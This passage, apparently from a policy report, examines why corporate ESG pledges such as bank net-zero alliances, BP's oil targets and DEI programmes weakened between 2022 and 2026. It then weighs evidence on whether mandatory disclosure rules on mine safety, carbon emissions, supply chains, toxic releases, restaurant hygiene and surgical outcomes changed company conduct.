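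A law passed after a voluntary pledge was not necessarily passed because of it. The cocoa companies made their pledge while Congress was pressing them to act, so it may have delayed a law rather than led to one. The Labor Department could also have paid for a survey of child labour without any pledge from the industry. The defenders' argument is strongest for the Accord, in which brands gave unions an enforceable right although no law required them to act. The text of the Voluntary Principles has helped people draft stricter rules, but the members' reports to one another remain confidential, so they are of little use to a legislator who wants to know whether the text worked.

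## What happened to ESG commitments when incentives changed, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, many ESG commitments became more expensive to keep and easier to abandon. Oil and gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so keeping a promise to pump less oil meant giving up more profit. In the United States, some members of Congress alleged that banks breached antitrust law by joining climate alliances, several states passed laws against ESG investing, and savers began to withdraw money from funds sold as sustainable. Donald Trump won the November 2024 election promising more drilling, and in January 2025 he signed an order against corporate diversity programmes.

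In the simple model of reputation, these changes raised the cost of keeping a promise and lowered the value of the trust it earned. Trust always has some value in that model, but by 2025 a public commitment could do a company more harm than good. Suppose a bank's membership of a climate alliance earns it goodwill worth 5 a year but causes legal and political harm worth 8. The bank is better off leaving, even if its climate promises cost nothing to keep.

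### The net-zero alliances

Banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under UN auspices in April 2021 and promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily. As late as March 2024, members voted to tighten the rules by setting targets for the share and bond issues they arrange for clients (UNEP FI, 2024). The table shows what happened to the alliance after that, based mostly on ESG Dive (2025).

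| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 to early January 2025 | Six big US banks leave, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| 15 April 2025 | Members loosen the rules, and the Dutch bank Triodos leaves in protest |
| July to August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The steering group calls a vote on ending membership and pauses the alliance's work |
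| 3 October 2025 | Members vote to end membership, and the alliance closes at once |

The American banks left the NZBA before Trump took office, so they were acting on what they expected and not on any new federal rule. The departures then spread to Canada, Britain and Switzerland, where the big banks also do business in the United States. Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts* reports that some banks in Southeast Asia, by contrast, said after the closure that they were still committed to decarbonising their portfolios. This suggests that American politics mattered more than any worldwide rise in the cost of cutting emissions.

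The Net Zero Banking Alliance tried to keep its members by loosening its rules. Before April 2025, banks had to set targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The alliance changed the limit to "well below" 2°C while "striving" for 1.5°C, and GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that it also removed mandatory targets. The chair told Reuters that the old rules no longer reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*).

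Potoski and Prakash described a choice between strict standards and a long list of members, but the alliance ended up with neither. Triodos left because the rules had become too weak, while HSBC, Barclays and UBS left despite the weaker rules. If those three were worried about belonging to any climate alliance, weaker targets gave them no reason to stay. The antitrust allegations also concerned membership, since competitors that set climate rules together can face an accusation of collusion that a bank setting its own target does not.

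Triodos's chief economist argued that voluntary commitments fail as soon as they threaten profits, and that only law is effective (Stegeman, 2025, in *Triodos Chief Economist calls for robust regulation beyond voluntary standards*). The timing fits his argument, though Triodos specialises in sustainable lending and could probably comply with a strict law more cheaply than its competitors. Legislators can also change their minds under pressure, as the EU did when it narrowed its reporting rules in the same years.

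The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for fund managers, suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. It also removed its commitment statement, its member list and the members' targets from its website, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Anyone checking a manager's conduct against its promise then had to find the promise elsewhere.

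In October 2025 the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). It relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 members, who set their own targets and report on them every year (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). Two American companies, T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management, signed only through their European and British arms (Marsh, *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance*, 2026). Incentives explain this more easily than their managers' beliefs about climate change do, since signing may be worth more to a company in London than in Texas.

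### BP's targets

In 2020 the oil company BP promised to produce 40 per cent less oil and gas by 2030, which was unusual for its industry. The table shows how BP changed that promise and two related emissions targets. It draws on BP's own record in *Our net zero ambition and aims* (2025), the 2020 announcement reproduced in DirectorsTalk's *BP sets out strategy to deliver net zero ambition*, and a Reuters report carried by Hart Energy. The percentages are cuts from 2019 levels by 2030.

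| | Oil and gas output | Emissions from the oil and gas it produces | Emissions from its own operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | 35–40% | 30–35% |
| February 2022 | 40% | 35–40% | 50% |
| February 2023 | 25% | 20–30% | 50% |
| February 2025 | No cut | No target | 45–50% |

BP now plans to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, about the same as the 2.36 million it produced in 2024. The original promise implied roughly 1.5 million.

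The target that BP largely kept covers far less of its emissions than the one it dropped. Its operations emitted about 55 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019, so a cut of 45 to 50 per cent would remove 25 to 28 million tonnes a year. The oil and gas it produced accounted for about 361 million tonnes, mostly when customers burned it, and the original target would have cut that by 126 to 144 million. A company can reduce emissions from its operations by fixing leaks and using cleaner power at its sites, but to reduce emissions from the oil and gas it produces, it has to produce less.

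BP made the 2023 cut without a shareholder vote, during a period of record profits for big oil companies (Morningstar). By 2025 its shares had done worse than those of Shell and ExxonMobil, and the activist investor Elliott had built a stake of about 5 per cent. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said demand for oil and gas was much stronger, and the move to renewable energy slower, than BP had expected five years earlier. He may well have been right, but a promise to produce less oil is most needed when demand for oil is rising.

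BP spent heavily on its 2020 targets before abandoning them, so they were more than publicity. In October 2026 it announced a charge of $3 billion to $4.5 billion on its low-carbon businesses, and Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) attributes much of BP's debt to an expensive move into renewable energy that earned less than planned. The targets failed because they were expensive and BP's directors were free to change them.

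### The retreat from diversity

Commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) faced much more direct pressure than climate targets. Trump's orders require companies with federal contracts to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes. In April 2026 IBM paid more than $17 million to settle allegations, which it did not admit, that it had broken anti-discrimination terms in its federal contracts. *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* reports that the Justice Department's objections covered conduct as far back as 2019 and included executive bonuses linked to demographic targets. Many companies had adopted their diversity programmes when these brought praise, and still had them when they began to bring investigations.

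Companies in the S&P 500 responded by publishing less.

| Share of S&P 500 companies that | 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mention diversity in the annual report they file with the securities regulator | 97% | 55% (early 2026) |
| Use "DEI" or a similar term in that report | 90% | 8% (early 2026) |
| Disclose how many women sit on the board | 91% | 60% (2025) |
| Disclose a link between executive pay and DEI goals | 68% | 35% (2025) |

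The first two rows come from Delikat and colleagues, the third from Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025) and the last from HR Dive.

Andrew Jones of the Conference Board, a business research group whose data are used in the last two rows, said in August 2025 that companies were rewording their commitments and handling them more quietly, not abandoning them. That was a fair reading at the time. In 2025, 40 per cent of S&P 500 companies substantially revised what their annual reports said about diversity, and only 19 per cent removed it. By early 2026, however, the share that said nothing on the subject had reached 45 per cent. The fall in bonuses linked to DEI also goes beyond rewording, unless companies still pay them without disclosing it.

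These figures cannot show how companies now treat women or minority staff. A company might delete a paragraph and still recruit as before. Disclosures about equal pay have stayed roughly constant. But outsiders can no longer easily find out, because companies have withdrawn much of the evidence along with their promises. Voluntary disclosure is least likely to last when its subject becomes controversial, which may be when the public most needs it.

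### Missed targets that nobody noticed

Companies risked little by missing a climate target, even when ESG was popular. A 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change* traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020, according to the summary by Lu, Kim and Jiang in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
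| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% | 3 companies |
| Reported no outcome | 320 | 31% | None |

The airline Finnair was among the companies whose targets disappeared. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the old target but contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045 (Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025)).

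Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports Lu's estimate, based on emissions data, that almost two-thirds of the silent companies whose targets for total emissions disappeared had missed them. If the same is true of all 320 silent companies, nearly 300 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported missing them. Most companies that reported a result had met their targets, but the 2020 targets were easier to meet because the pandemic grounded aircraft and closed factories that year.

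Companies that missed their targets rarely drew attention to it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it. Journalists mostly relied on what companies told them, and they covered only three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted.

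On average, missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, its environmental ratings, the tone of its press coverage or the number of shareholder proposals it received, but announcing a new target brought favourable coverage and better ESG ratings. If a company gets most of the reputational benefit when it announces a target, it has little to lose by missing it. The simple model of reputation assumes instead that a company earns the benefit year by year and loses it when caught breaking its promise.

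The few companies that were open about failing may have done worse than those that said nothing. FedEx and Kraft Heinz admitted missing their targets and made headlines. Their shares then fell relative to the market, and they received shareholder proposals on the environment. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and share prices fall for many reasons. But other managers could easily conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

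Aldy, Bolton and colleagues, in *Behind Schedule*, also found little sign that investors punish companies for falling behind on their pledges. They compared large and mid-sized American companies' actual cuts with the pace their pledges required and found 72 per cent behind over ten years. Some of these companies may still meet their targets, because the calculation assumes equal progress every year and a company may plan its largest cuts for later. The shortfalls varied widely within each industry. A shared shock such as an energy crisis should have set similar companies back by similar amounts, so the variation suggests that many companies had promised too much.

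### Why courts rarely enforce a pledge

A company that misses a public target has usually broken no law. Normally nobody can sue to enforce a pledge on a website, because it is made to the public rather than to a specific party. The Bangladesh Accord was a contract, so the unions that were party to it could demand that companies keep their commitments.

Someone could instead accuse the company of deceiving the public, but consumer law is poorly suited to such cases. Bédat (2025), in *Legal Accountability for Corporate Targets on Environmental and Social Impacts*, explains that American consumer law protects a product's buyers from deception and does not cover the harm a company does to everyone else. It also works best on claims that can be checked now. If a shirt's label says the factory used renewable energy, an investigator can look at the factory's electricity contracts. But if a company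 promises to reach net zero by 2050, missing the target would not prove that the promise was a lie. An accuser would need evidence that the managers never meant to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it.

To recover money under securities law, investors also generally have to show that the statement mattered to the value of their shares and that they lost money because it was false. But Ko and Prakash found that climate pledges hardly moved share prices, and Lu and colleagues found the same for missed targets. Investors therefore have little loss to claim for.

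Companies also choose words that make their climate goals less binding. ExxonMobil called its 2022 net-zero plan an "ambition". In the record of its targets, BP lists "aims" and "objective" among the words that mark a statement about the future, and invokes a 1995 US law that protects such statements from some investor lawsuits. BP also makes its 2050 goals depend on supportive government policies, so it could blame governments if it missed them.

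Stricter rules on what companies may claim could lead them to avoid making commitments altogether. Bédat warns that remedies in consumer law often have this effect, and she would prefer legislation that requires measurable progress.

The US government could pursue IBM because the company had certified its compliance as a condition of being paid, and the US False Claims Act penalises false certifications of this kind. A company's promise to the public about diversity or carbon carries no such penalty. A government that wanted to enforce climate or safety promises could write them into its purchasing contracts, though the next government could rewrite those contracts, as the one that pursued IBM did.

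### What lasted

Some companies publicized their commitments less without abandoning them. *Emission Impossible* (Jones 2026) reports that 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies still disclosed a climate target in 2025. Few of the sustainability executives the Conference Board polled said their companies were giving up on climate action entirely, and many said they were becoming more careful about what they published. A bank that left the alliance could also keep its own targets. Its lending is better evidence of whether it did than its assurances, but the alliance no longer exists to collect the figures.

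Emissions data are less encouraging than the executives' statements. Among S&P 500 companies with a target for direct emissions (those from their own vehicles, boilers and factories), 58 per cent reported flat or rising emissions between 2021 and 2025. For emissions by suppliers and customers, the figure was 62 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect recovery from the pandemic, which still held down activity in 2021, and a flat trend over four years does not mean that a company will miss a target for 2030 or 2050. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that most companies are quietly keeping their promises.

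GlobeScan's *Companies Are Making Hard Choices on Sustainability Commitments* (July 2026) reports that 71 per cent of sustainability professionals surveyed said at least one of their company's commitments was at risk of being scaled back, while 24 per cent expected their company to keep them all. Respondents most often named diversity as at risk (44 per cent), followed by public advocacy on sustainability policy (23 per cent). Fewer named human rights due diligence or climate investment.

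The survey covered 124 people at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, who answered online in April and May 2026. Even if they were a random sample, the 71 per cent could be about 8 points too high or too low, and people who worry about their programmes may be more willing to answer. Respondents were asked which commitments had been "most at risk", so they could name one that the company later kept. The survey also counted a company that might trim one minor programme the same as one that might drop everything. The ranking is probably more reliable than the 71 per cent, and it matches what companies have done, since they have retreated furthest on diversity, where the legal danger is greatest.

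Cost also helps to explain which commitments survived. In the Conference Board's poll, 55 per cent of executives named cost and competing uses of capital as a reason for changing or delaying a climate target, more than named any other reason. Progress has been best on emissions from purchased electricity. At the typical S&P 500 company, these emissions fell by about 39 per cent between 2021 and 2025 based on the local grid's average emissions, and by about 59 per cent if contracts for renewable power are counted. Saving electricity also lowers a company's bills, and a long-term contract to buy wind power binds the company even after it loses interest.

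This is weaker support for voluntary commitments than it seems. A company that saves money by cutting its electricity use might have done so without a pledge, and some of the reduction came from power companies generating cleaner electricity. The gain can also disappear when a company finds a more profitable use for electricity. Jones reports that Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34 per cent in 2025, largely because of its data centres.

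Aldy and colleagues suggest in *Behind Schedule* that companies make pledges last by tying them to executive pay or to the interest rate on their debt. Links to pay may not last either. The share of companies reporting that they tied executive pay to diversity fell by almost half in a single year, and directors who set a bonus can remove it. A loan agreement should be harder to change because the lender would have to agree.

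BP's directors could not drop one of the company's climate commitments on their own, because shareholders had made it part of the company's constitution. Resolutions passed in 2015 and 2019 required BP to make extra disclosures about climate change. In April 2026 the board asked shareholders to revoke both resolutions, arguing that newer disclosure laws had largely overtaken them (PRI's *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*). The proposal needed 75 per cent of the vote, according to Quartz (2026), and got 47.47 per cent (bp's *Result of AGM* (2026)). The wealth manager Rathbones voted against the board partly to preserve the 2019 resolution's link between BP's reporting and the Paris climate agreement. BP must therefore keep publishing the information, although it has given up the cut in oil and gas production that its directors had promised on their own authority.

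## What companies did after disclosure became compulsory

Under a disclosure law, many companies must, like BP, keep publishing whether or not their directors want to. The law usually doesn't cover every company, so researchers can use the others as a comparison group. In two of the best-studied cases, the law revealed almost nothing new because it made companies repeat, in a more prominent place, figures that the public could already look up.

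### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous eighteen months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. One of the state's senators then added a section to the Dodd-Frank bill that requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice whenever they receive an imminent danger order, which marks a particularly serious breach.

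All mine operators already had to report their safety records to the federal mine regulator, which published them on its website. Dodd-Frank then required SEC-registered companies to include this information in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could therefore isolate the effect of repeating the information to investors, by comparing these companies' mines with mines belonging to other owners. Relative to the other mines, safety citations fell by about 11 per cent, injuries by 13 per cent and labour productivity by 0.9 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

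The improvement in mine safety was probably real. Mines report their own injuries, so managers could have lowered the count by not recording minor ones, but government inspectors write the citations, and those fell by a similar proportion. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, adds that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine could not improve its figure just by receiving fewer visits. The improvement came with a small drop in productivity, so that a mine that once needed 1,000 hours of labour to produce a given amount of coal would now need about 1,009.

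Christensen, Floyd and colleagues think repeating the information in SEC filings worked because investors had not been looking at the regulator's website or could not understand it. They describe the filings as "effectively the billboards of the financial community". When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website, and the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. Managers who expect such a reaction have a reason to prevent further orders.

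But the evidence on share prices is mixed. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss after an imminent danger order at only 0.39 per cent of a company's value. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' compulsory safety disclosures, and in most cases no evidence of a reaction even to a miner's death. Investor pressure may therefore not be the whole explanation. Executives may also watch the number of injuries more closely when they have to report it to shareholders.

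The comparison also cannot fully separate the rule's effect from that of the Upper Big Branch explosion. The mine belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so listed mine owners might have become more careful even without the new rule. The rule does nothing for miners whose employers are not registered with the SEC, and Woody argues that disclosure cannot fully achieve mine safety until it applies to every mining company.

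### Carbon in British annual reports

Since late 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Before that, outsiders could look up the emissions of individual power stations and factories in the public register of the EU's emissions trading system, but they had to find out which company owned each site and add up the figures themselves.

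*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares companies covered by the British rule with listed companies elsewhere in western Europe from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, and their emissions per unit of sales by about 10 per cent. Their gross margins did not change significantly. Downar and colleagues calculate that even at €100 a tonne, a typical company in the sample could cut its emissions by a tenth for about €10 million a year.

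More than two-thirds of the British companies had already been answering CDP's voluntary survey on emissions, so the law had an effect beyond that of voluntary disclosure. CDP had no binding standard for the figures and did not require verification, whereas the law called for accepted methods and allowed fines for careless directors. Downar and colleagues suggest that the law completed an unravelling that had stalled.

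They also had unusually good data. Companies in the trading system have to pay for their emissions, so the EU makes them hire accredited verifiers, and the method of measurement stayed the same when the British rule took effect. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a reduction of about 16 per cent, but relied on voluntary reports and commercial estimates. An earlier draft by Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) had put the reduction at 14 to 18 per cent and found a 9 per cent rise in production costs, which higher sales almost offset. All three estimates show that emissions fell, but the size of the effect and its cost depend heavily on the method.

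Other British policies may account for some of the reduction. The same regulations introduced further environmental reporting, and British power producers faced a separate emissions charge in these years. The register counts only what a site itself emits, so a manufacturer that closes its own power plant and buys electricity instead will appear to have improved, regardless of what fuel its new supplier burns.

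Companies may have moved some emissions to their suppliers, which the British rule did not cover. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (2024) found that after 2013 the companies' own reported emissions fell while estimated emissions in their supply chains rose. Data on the suppliers' own direct emissions supported this finding. CDP has estimated that emissions in a company's value chain average 11.4 times the total from its own operations and purchased energy. At that ratio, a rise of about 0.7 per cent in value-chain emissions would cancel an 8 per cent cut in that total.

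*Migration of Global Supply Chains* found a similar pattern across several countries. After a government mandated ESG disclosure, companies chose more new suppliers in countries where enforcement of such rules was weak and outsiders could learn less about a supplier's conduct.

### California's questions about suppliers

A law can try to close this gap by requiring disclosure about suppliers. California's supply-chain transparency law of 2010 requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains, but it doesn't require them to do anything else. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* describes a study of the law by Guoman She, an accounting researcher in Hong Kong, which found that disclosure demonstrably affected both companies and their suppliers.

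Companies covered by the law did more due diligence, and their suppliers' human rights performance improved, according to the study's abstract on Guoman She's HKU Business School page. The effects were stronger where companies faced more pressure from campaigning groups and socially conscious shareholders, as theory would predict, because a disclosure has no consequences for a company if nobody reads it.

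This result calls for more caution than the one on carbon because outsiders cannot measure how a factory treats its workers as reliably as a verifier can measure the fuel a power station burns. Auditors have often reported good conditions in clothing factories after relying on false records, and more due diligence could produce more such records as well as better treatment. Still, this is one of the few studies to find that requiring companies to report on their suppliers changed anything for the suppliers.

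### The Toxics Release Inventory

People often cite the US Toxics Release Inventory as proof that publicity alone can reduce pollution, and the reported reductions are large. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, reports that releases fell 42 per cent from their 1988 level, a reduction of nearly 1.5 billion pounds of chemicals a year. ENR's *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down* states that reported releases to the air fell a further 57 per cent between 2007 and 2017.

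It is much harder to show that disclosure caused these reductions. Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before the law took effect, so researchers cannot tell whether releases were already falling. The law also covered the big polluters in the main industries at once, which left no obvious comparison group. The Mackinac Center attributes the decline mostly to higher productivity and better technology. Electric utilities accounted for the largest part of the later fall in air releases, and many of them were replacing coal with gas in those years to save money.

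The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also expanded the list of chemicals, which began with about 300 and doubled to more than 600 in 1995. It has changed the reporting thresholds and the kinds of business that must report as well. Adding a chemical raises the national total and raising a threshold lowers it, even if actual releases stay the same. The 42 per cent figure counts only the original chemicals, so additions to the list don't affect it.

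A more serious doubt is whether the reports are accurate. Plants supply their own figures, which are often estimates rather than measurements. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that the EPA's monitors measured. Where companies reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show matching ones. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses, so some mismatch is normal even if every plant is honest. But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution* also warns that companies' estimates sometimes dramatically understate pollution, and that the inventory omits whole industries.

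The reports do contain some truth, however. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) linked the inventory to American birth and death records. Where plants reported larger releases, babies were born earlier and weighed less, and for several chemicals more of them died. Invented figures would be unlikely to predict infant health, so at least some of the reported reductions must have been real, whatever caused them.

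These doubts also apply to the research on Responsible Care, which used the same inventory. An error common to all plants would largely cancel out when researchers compared members with other companies, but an error that changed when a company joined the program would distort the comparison.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results.

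In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that customers responded to restaurants' hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 per cent more than it would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

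The study also made a rare comparison of compulsory and voluntary disclosure. Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there received a grade card but could choose whether to display it. Hygiene improved nearly as much in those cities as where display was compulsory. This supports the theory of unravelling, at least where an inspector has already produced a grade in a standard format. But the restaurants may also have improved because they expected display to become compulsory soon.

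*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grading since the 20 per cent figure was published, and that officials or commentators cited the figure in 61 per cent of the debates the paper identified. But when Ho and colleagues collected data for more years, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades began. Much of the fall in illness was the end of that outbreak. The table compares reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles with those in neighbouring Orange County, which never graded its restaurants.

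| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie's data on hospital admissions began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked, and their comparison group included northern California, which the outbreak had not reached. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, they found the same apparent effect of grades in places that had not changed their grading. The outbreak probably came from a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded by testing and vaccinating their hens.

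In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the decline in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling since 1994. If the grades had caused the drop across the region, it should also have appeared in Los Angeles first, but it appeared everywhere in the same quarter. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is better, so the Los Angeles hospital data are not good evidence that grading prevents illness.

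The finding on revenue still stands, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it. Grading may also have worked elsewhere. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a reduction in infections attributed to the city's grades, based on a comparison with the rest of the state. But the same kind of comparison went wrong in California, where the rest of the state had a different food supply and a different outbreak.

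Higher grades do not prove that kitchens are cleaner, either. In New York, 35 per cent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. But an inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may be reluctant to give one. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

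### Surgeons and sicker patients

Disclosure did the most harm in heart surgery. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations at each hospital in December 1990, and later for each surgeon. Pennsylvania did the same in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look worse than they were. But a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the state database records, and can improve a published record by turning away patients who look likely to die.

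Suppose a hospital has 110 heart patients and can operate on 100. Ninety are fairly healthy and have a 1 per cent chance of dying with or without surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10 per cent chance of dying if they have the operation and 20 per cent if they don't. The table shows what happens if the hospital stops operating on half of the very ill patients and operates on healthier ones instead.

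| | Operates on all 20 very ill patients | Operates on 10 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Published death rate after surgery | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Expected deaths among all 110 patients | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The published record improves by about a third, while one more patient dies.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether report cards had led hospitals and surgeons to avoid sicker patients. They used the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 and compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with the other states. After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than earlier ones, by 2 to 5 per cent relative to patients elsewhere, on a measure based on hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients, whom a hospital cannot easily turn away, showed no such change, so the population itself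 had not become healthier. In one survey the paper cites, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of report cards.

They therefore followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Surgeons in the two states performed more bypasses, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and the share who had a second heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the increase was not significant in another. Treatment took longer to begin, and hospitals spent more on both groups.

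Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements because they looked only at patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues also found, in their own data, that death rates among bypass patients fell by about a percentage point, which they attribute to the healthier mix of patients.

The report cards did bring one benefit: more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. When Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, they still found harm to sicker patients, but the rise in spending was no longer significant. They caution that they measured only the first few years. Over a longer period, hospitals with bad figures might improve their surgery, which would help all patients.

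### When a mandate changes conduct

Hombach and Sellhorn, two accounting researchers, surveyed the evidence on corporate reporting rules. As Downar and colleagues summarise it, they list several conditions for a rule to change what companies do. The rule must define precisely what companies report and make them comply. It must add information or make existing information easier to find, and the information must matter to a company's value. Managers must also be able and motivated to improve the results they report.

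The British carbon rule met these conditions fairly well. Investors and customers could compare companies' totals, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, and directors risked a fine. But companies with many sites, several lines of business and more of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts, perhaps because their head offices found cuts harder to organise. The American mine rule also had a comparable measure, and its regulator already collected the data and sent inspectors. California's law is less precise about what companies must say, and its effects were strongest where campaigners and shareholders helped enforce it.

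People can act on a disclosure only if they have something to withhold from the company, as mutual funds do when they sell shares and diners do when they choose another restaurant. Gibbons (2024), in *The Financially Material Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure*, studied 40 national laws and found that environmental and social reporting was associated with more institutional investment and affected how companies invested and raised money. This shows that investors used the information, but they can do so without factories becoming cleaner. Chen and colleagues, cited by Downar and colleagues, found cleaner air and water in Chinese cities after companies there had to publish CSR reports. They also argue that those companies became less profitable, so the improvement may have cost more there than in Britain.

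Public reporting on bypass surgery used a precise measure and had an attentive audience, but it still left the sickest patients worse off. Surgeons could improve their figures more easily by choosing patients than by operating better. Similarly, a company can sometimes lower its reported emissions by buying from a dirtier supplier. Legislators can reduce this problem by measuring the whole population at risk, as Dranove and colleagues did when they followed every heart attack patient, or by including suppliers in a carbon total. Both approaches make the data harder to collect and check.

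Governments can also require the conduct itself. Indonesia requires limited-liability companies in industries related to natural resources to carry out CSR. *Corporate Social Responsibility, Production, and Environment* (Fujisaki 2026) found that the companies covered expanded their CSR work, disclosed more about the environment, earned better environmental ratings and reduced their carbon emissions. The law required action, and disclosure increased at the same time, so the study cannot show how much disclosure contributed to the better ratings and lower emissions. But a duty to act depends less on investors' attention than a duty to disclose does.

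That difference matters more now than when researchers collected most of this evidence. The mine-safety study appeared in 2017, and Downar and colleagues' data end in 2018, when money was flowing into ESG funds and executives could expect to be rewarded for better figures. Neither study covers the years after 2022, when that reward shrank. A law can't make investors care about the figures, even if it makes companies keep publishing them.

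## Weak compliance with disclosure laws, and their repeal

Some companies publish nothing even when a law requires it. The British carbon rule was backed by fines and the American mine rule by inspectors, but many disclosure laws have neither. Governments can also repeal disclosure laws, and several times since 2017 they have narrowed them or stopped enforcing them.

### A duty without a penalty

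The UK Modern Slavery Act leaves the content of a company's yearly statement almost entirely to the company. It lists topics that a statement "may" include, so a business can lawfully publish one that covers none of them, as Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* points out. If a business publishes no statement, the Home Secretary can ask a court to order one. There has never been any enforcement action, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026).

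In 2019 an independent review commissioned by the Home Secretary cited an estimate that about 40 per cent of the businesses covered by the law were not complying at all. The review added that some of the others treated their statements as a formality. The estimate is rough because the government had no list of those businesses.

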